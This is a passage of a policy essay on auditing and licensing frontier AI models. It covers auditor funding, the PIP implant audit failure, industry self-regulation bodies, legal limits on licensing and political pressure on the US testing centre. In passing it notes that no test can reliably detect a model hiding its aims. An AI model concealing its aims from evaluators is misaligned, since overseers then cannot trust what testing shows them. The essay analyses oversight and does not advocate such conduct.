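Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund much like the pool in Gujarat. Developers would pay in advance, on a scale based on the work involved. A fund administrator, governed separately from the licensing authority, would choose the IVO and pay it after each stage, whatever it found. A developer could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its replacement. The fund would reserve part of the money for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original auditor could block its use.

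They cite the accounting oversight board as a model because listed companies have to pay for it. It is a good precedent for collecting the money but a weaker one for assigning auditors, because the companies still choose and pay their own accountants. Gujarat is the better precedent for assignment. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their IVOs, and Illinois makes them hire their auditors directly. Illinois will also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, so if legislators decided to pool the money for audits, the state could collect it in the same way.

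### The breast implants nobody tested

Paying auditors properly does little good if they examine the wrong things. In the European Union, makers of many medical devices need approval from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national government has designated. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system.

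TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants inspected. PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

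In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. Later that year the EU adopted a regulation that requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by reading a developer's safety framework and testing a model that the developer had prepared for the audit. The auditor should instead choose some model versions, logs and test results to inspect without notice, and check that the safeguards the framework describes are actually running. It should also compare the company's account with records kept for other purposes. Records of PIP's silicone purchases could have exposed the fraud, and an AI company's computing records might reveal a training run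 or an evaluation missing from its report.

However, surprise checks are better at catching a company's lies than at finding problems the company does not know about. PIP knew what was in its implants, and a laboratory could identify the wrong silicone. But Anthropic only learned in August of its January break-in, and no test can reliably detect whether a model is hiding its aims.

The implant scandal also led to years of litigation over whether TÜV should compensate the women. The Great American AI Act draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so an auditor that never looked at the product through carelessness would probably be safe. But without protection, a small nonprofit might not dare to audit a company whose failure could cause billions of dollars of damage. Capping an IVO's liability at its insurance coverage would keep some financial pressure on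 it to be careful without driving small auditors away.

### A regulator run by the industry

Some developers would prefer a single body run by the industry. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers fund it, but those who deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

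Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an AI equivalent on July 14, 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. If a bad result could then stop a release, the scheme would be a form of approval regulation, with the industry paying for the tests.

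The White House was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials wanted to give companies more certainty after the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and the delay to OpenAI's. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but went no further, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 (2026) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

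The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their discussions before Dario Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

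The new body would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Members of the working group disagreed about whether the body should also test models itself, since CAISI already does this but may lack the resources to do enough. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan does not yet set out any enforcement powers.

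Those missing powers matter more than the resemblance to FINRA, because a broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep selling investments to the public, while an AI company that left a voluntary body could carry on as before. The three founders would also strongly influence rules that might later apply to their competitors. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably not be covered at first, and that some in the industry fear the standards could become a barrier to smaller rivals.

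The Council on Foreign Relations article, by two former government AI officials and a specialist in digital policy, suggests that funders outside the industry pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies; FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable.

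On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies promised strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that these steps might later become law.

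The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted a new regulator, but it leaves companies to arrange their own audits. Kalkar and colleagues think this repeats the mistake of the credit-rating system. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws a similar lesson from finance and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight. Once California has designated auditors, companies that want outsiders to take their audits seriously could start by hiring them.

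## Authority, accountability and public trust

A state licence can show that an auditor is competent and reasonably independent. But a developer that loses months of sales, or a hospital that loses a model it relies on, will also ask what right the auditor had to decide. Ordinary administrative law suggests six tests: whether a law gives the auditor its authority, whether the developer knew the criteria in advance, whether the auditor gives reasons, whether anyone can appeal, whether the auditor is free from political and commercial pressure, and whether the people affected accept its judgement.

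These tests apply more strictly to checkers with more power. An agency that can keep a model off the market should pass all of them. A researcher who only publishes an opinion needs no statute and doesn't have to offer appeals, because the developer can ignore the opinion. But the opinion becomes harder to ignore once governments and customers start to act on it.

The table applies every test except acceptance, for which the best evidence comes from opinion polls.

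| | US government | EU AI Office | Chinese regulators | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None for general licensing; export law can block some models | The AI Act | The 2023 measures, which mention an assessment and a filing but no licence | None, and none needed to publish |
| Criteria known in advance | No; the hacking benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | Mostly, though developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk | Yes, in a national standard | Sometimes; testers often keep questions secret so that developers can't train on them |
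| Reasons | The June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern | Formal decisions must include them | Companies get feedback; the public sees only a list of successes | Usually detailed, minus what the developer removes |
| Appeal | Courts, though their review of export controls is limited | The EU's courts | In practice, companies adjust the model and reapply | None; a developer can publish a reply or end access |
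| Freedom from pressure | Weak; the testing centre answers to political appointees | Partial; the office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European industry | Weak; officials enforce the government's political line | Partial; researchers need donors' money and developers' permission |

China does better than the United States at publishing its criteria, which shows the limits of tests like these. A company in China can find out in advance which kinds of political answers will fail, but publishing the criteria does not make it right to fail those answers.

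### Why an American licence needs a statute

American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and a president can't give them new powers by order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. In recent years the Court has developed the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic or political importance.

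Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think Congress would have to pass a new law to license AI models because of this doctrine. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reaches the same conclusion about the June order. The order promised not to create a compulsory licence, but it could not lawfully have done so anyway, because it named no statute authorising one. The article expects courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

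A new law would have to be specific enough to survive in court and flexible enough to stay useful. Mark and Scher consider slow administrative procedure one of the largest obstacles to approval regulation, since an agency may take longer to write a rule than a developer takes to replace its model. Congress could address this by specifying the dangers and the standard of proof in the statute and letting the agency update the tests. Leaving the agency to fill large gaps would be risky, because since 2024 courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

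An administration can avoid much of this by using export and emergency laws that Congress has already passed, which give officials wide discretion. The Commerce Department needed no new statute in June, when its export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable and Mythos for Americans as well as foreigners.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual duty to consult the public and from ordinary court review. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't ask a judge to rule on whether the decision was reasonable.

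Emergency powers have a similar appeal. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict dealings that involve foreign interests, but it exempts informational materials, and a developer would surely invoke that exemption. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report test results under another old law, the Defense Production Act. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might let the government restrict a dangerous model in a true emergency, whereas approval regulation is meant to prevent the emergency well in advance.

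Speed is the best argument for using these powers. If officials learned that a model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen, few people would want them to wait for Congress. But the same powers let officials act without saying what would make a model safe enough. Just Security's article describes a style of government in which officials control access to things people need, which lets them reward allies and punish enemies. It notes that the June order never defines the "trusted partners" who get a model early or limits how long they can have it to themselves. Leading developers might be comfortable with this if they expect to be on good terms with the White House.

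So far, the worry about indefinite private access has not come true. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, though the order would not have prevented a much longer one.

### Whether model weights are speech

Requiring a licence to release a model could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something before anyone has judged it unlawful. If releasing a model counts as publishing, a licensing law is a prior restraint.

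The leading case on whether software is speech involved an encryption program called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote it in the 1990s and wanted to share it, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both his paper and the program's source code were speech, so the restriction was unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit appeals court later distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher point out that the case isn't binding precedent, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

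Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about California's SB 1047, makes the best case that a safety law could restrict the release of model weights. Weights look more like object code than source code, since an enormous automated process produces them and no human can read them. Experts need months to work out even part of what a medium-sized model's weights do. A restriction on weights that help people build weapons therefore concerns what the weights do, and courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of that kind even on readable source code. The article compares such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

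Whether a model's answers are protected speech is a harder question, because they are plainly language. Salib (2024) argues that they aren't protected. An AI system's answer is no more the asker's speech than another person's answer would be, and it doesn't express the developer's thoughts "any more than a child's speech is her parents' expression". Salib accepts that the First Amendment would still apply in a weaker form, because a rule about AI can indirectly make it harder for people to speak.

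The opposing case can rest on the rights of the public and of developers, without showing that a machine has a right to speak. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies partly on the public's right to receive information from any source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive foreign communist propaganda. The Court protected the readers' constitutional rights even though the foreign authors had no claim under the Constitution. Barthold also cites the right to editorial control, which the Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. He argues that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's aims and designs its safeguards. Another article in Lawfare goes further and treats language models themselves as "pure speech", so the government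 would have to meet the hardest constitutional test.

Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply it to laws that single out particular subjects or opinions. A law that regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher think most AI safety rules would pass intermediate scrutiny. They are less sure about strict scrutiny, though they point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help a rule about biological weapons more than one about losing control of AI, because some judges might find that risk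 too speculative.

Whether licensing survived in court would therefore depend largely on what the agency tested. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures conduct. A test of whether it will write instructions for a weapon is partly about text, and a developer could argue that training the model to pass also changes what it says about other things. Courts would almost certainly reject a test of its political opinions, so an American agency could not simply copy China's list of 31 risks. Even the 2024 Lawfare article, which defends safety laws, agrees that a ban on AI criticism of the government would be unconstitutional.

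The readers' argument seems the hardest for defenders of a licensing law to answer, because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the words. But it is much stronger against a ban on certain answers than against delaying a model's release while testers check whether it can attack a power grid, because readers can get most lawful information from other models during the delay.

Regulating open-weight models raises a sharper free-speech issue than regulating hosted ones, because putting a file online for anyone to download looks a lot like publication. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections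 into any licensing law.

Courts have defined those protections, mostly in cases about film censorship and permits for public events. The agency must have clear standards and decide promptly. The applicant must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal. These requirements are close to the tests of a legitimate checker, so a fair law would already meet most of them. The requirement for a prompt decision would be the hardest to meet, because judges used to cases about films and parades might not consider ten months prompt.

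Mark and Scher's paper comes from a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) describes the paper as a starting point.

A rule that classified AI research as secret would be more vulnerable in court than a licensing requirement. To stop someone publishing an article, the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a court blocked a magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The government could cite Hiroshima as evidence of the harm nuclear weapons cause, but it has no comparable evidence for AI.

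### Who controls the US testing centre

A statute can give an agency authority but can't by itself make the agency's findings honest. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has less protection than most agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that some of its functions are not established by law.

In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while it implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months, which the department confirmed to CyberScoop for *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

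Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the department in August to justify the removal of Fall and his predecessor Collin Burns, the blocking of the reports, and the disappearance of documents about the centre's agreements with developers. He was particularly concerned that the centre's findings on how Chinese models manipulate content had not been published. The administration might have been expected to welcome publicity on this subject, so a wish to protect American companies can't fully explain why the findings were not published.

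In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

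On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

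There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. White House coordination is normal for national security work, and several agencies would have to respond if a model turned out to be dangerous. But an informal reporting line is worse than a formal one, because nobody outside can tell who gave an instruction or hold that person responsible. The lack of reports makes outside scrutiny harder still. If the centre published its methods and findings, other researchers could repeat some of the tests and might notice interference.

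The original reason for the pause has also become less convincing, because the administration finished the order's framework in August and the centre had still not resumed publication in November. In September an ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

A related problem is that the testing centre may have had no say in the White House's first response to Mythos. Transformer cites a Politico list of the officials who weighed in, which includes two cabinet secretaries, the national cyber director and several White House aides, but nobody from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. It makes sense for elected leaders and their appointees to decide how much risk the country should accept, but they should hear from the people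 who test models before they decide.

Commercial pressure is harder to see than political pressure. On NIST's page about its duties, the centre describes itself as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, and it depends on companies for access to unreleased models. An agency that needs companies' cooperation may hesitate to embarrass them. A legal duty to publish a short report on every model it tests, within a fixed time, would protect the centre from both political and commercial pressure, because neither the White House nor a developer could then ask it to stay silent.

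### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use shows why developers might fear political control over model releases. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

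In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

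The rulings concern different laws, so both could survive. The government reasonably argues that an army can't rely on software whose maker might restrict it in the middle of an operation. But it could have avoided that problem by buying from another company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) that the Pentagon's real motive was to punish the company, which would violate the First Amendment even if the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

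The dispute was not about whether Claude was safe to release, but it matters for testing because Anthropic gives the same government early access to its models and tells it about their faults. A company that expects officials to use such information against it in an unrelated dispute has good reason to share less.

### Retaliation and the courts

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks any requirement for government approval before release would invite this kind of abuse. It argues that whoever decides when a model is safe enough can also delay models from a company the administration dislikes, and that the temptation is greater with AI because models produce political and other expressive content. It also expects companies to capture the regulator and use it against their rivals.

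Cato's main example is the June action against Fable, from which it concludes that companies that don't submit to the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The example doesn't quite support that, since Anthropic had submitted Fable to government testing before launch and lost the model anyway, which is, if anything, more worrying for developers.

Cato dislikes approval regulation, but it also provides part of the best reply to its own objection. It considers the informal American arrangement worse in some ways, because a system created by Congress would come with published reasons, appeals and limits on the agency. An administration could still try to punish a company under such a system, but it would have to invent a technical reason, put it in writing and defend it before a judge, who could check how the agency had treated similar models.

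The Pentagon case partly supports this reply, because one court found that the government had retaliated. It also shows how slow and uncertain the remedy can be. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first hearing, while the supply-chain dispute has gone on for months. A developer may win its appeal after the model has lost most of its value. A licensing statute would need a fast track for appeals, and perhaps a rule that a refusal lapses after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. Such a rule would sometimes allow the release of a dangerous model because the government was slow to prove its case, so it would suit ordinary disputes better than those involving the most extreme dangers.

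Court review is also a poor defence against favours. A company that gets an easy approval won't appeal, and its competitors may never see the evidence. Publishing the reasons for approvals as well as refusals would help.

### The ties of independent evaluators

Independent researchers have few formal powers to abuse, so critics focus mostly on their backgrounds and professional ties. METR, the most influential independent research group, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employee Paul Christiano. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. The field is small, and people in it often know one another from earlier jobs and may want to work at a developer later.

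Many of them also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members often rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. Several of Anthropic's founders and early backers also have ties to the movement. Cotra, a METR researcher, used to work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to it.

Public testers also face doubts about their objectivity. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to Christiano's expected appointment at the US AI Safety Institute because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. He got the job the next month.

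Critics conclude from these ties that evaluators will go easy on developers because the developers' safety staff are their friends, or that evaluators will exaggerate the danger because they already believed in it. Both could be true of the same evaluator, who might trust a company's staff too readily and also spend too much time on distant catastrophes.

METR's main defence is its rules on money and disclosure. It takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing power. It publishes the terms of its access and states whether redactions affected its conclusions. Its record also counts against the charges that it is too friendly to developers and that it spreads alarm about rapid progress. It called Anthropic's August risk report far from adequate, and in July 2025 it published a randomised trial in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers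 about 19% slower.

This defence works better against the charge of dishonesty than against that of a shared outlook. People who agree about what matters can do careful, honest work and still leave out questions that others would have asked. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both "industry and ideological capture", and argue that the risk of capture grows when assessors work inside companies on the companies' terms. They would have legislators set the criteria for which risks need independent review, and evaluators apply them. That would be a sensible division, but Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a broader market.

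Choosing evaluators from a wider range of fields would help more than looking for people without opinions. Experts in hospital safety, labour law or child psychology also have assumptions, but different ones. A reviewer with no ties to AI companies would often know too little about frontier models to find problems.

Nobody elected or appointed METR's staff. The same is true of journalists, whose reports can ruin a company, but people mostly accept this because anyone can become a journalist and readers can compare several accounts. Readers can't do that when a developer gives only one group private access. METR's researchers at Anthropic have seen evidence about the speed of AI progress that members of Congress probably have not, yet Anthropic chose these researchers and the public can't replace them.

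METR is a private group that is not accountable to voters, which is tolerable while it only publishes its opinion. If a law made a release depend on that opinion, a public authority would have to appoint the assessor, set its criteria and hear appeals. Otherwise, a private group would be making decisions that affect millions of people.

### What polls measure

Americans strongly support testing and rules for AI. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nine out of ten respondents supported guardrails for AI systems, and 86% favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for developers even if AI development slowed down. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite the poll, don't give its sample or the full wording of its questions, which matters because hardly anyone opposes guardrails in the abstract.

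Asking people to accept a trade-off makes a poll more informative. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question didn't include how long the delay would be or what respondents might lose.

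When the same survey asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies. A 2025 poll by Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private auditors, had a similar result. According to Kalkar and colleagues, 56% trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails, 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organizations, and 70% called them "an important first step". Most respondents had probably never heard of these organizations before the poll described them, so the last two figures may reflect the description more than settled opinion.

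People are much less confident in existing institutions. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

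These results are consistent, because someone can want the government to require tests but doubt that it will do the job well, just as they can support having a police force but distrust the local police. It would therefore overstate the results to cite the 86% as support for a particular agency or the 62% as evidence that the public doesn't want regulation.

Polls showing that the public favors independent experts have the same weakness. None of these surveys asked about METR, Apollo Research or CAISSI, and few people would have known enough to give an informed answer. People probably take "independent expert" to mean a professor with no stake in the outcome, rather than a small nonprofit that depends on a developer for access. A more useful poll would describe a real evaluator, including who pays it and who grants it access, and ask whether people would accept its verdict on a model they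 use every day. It would also have to be recent, since the Gallup and Pew surveys came before the break-ins and government interventions of 2026.

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the US government's car testing, in which officials crash cars into walls, study how the impact would affect a human body and publish the results. Buyers can use the ratings to compare cars whatever they think of the agency, and researchers can check the ratings against real accidents. AI testers could start building a similar record by publishing specific predictions, such as how soon attackers will get past a new model's safeguards, and later reporting how often they were right.
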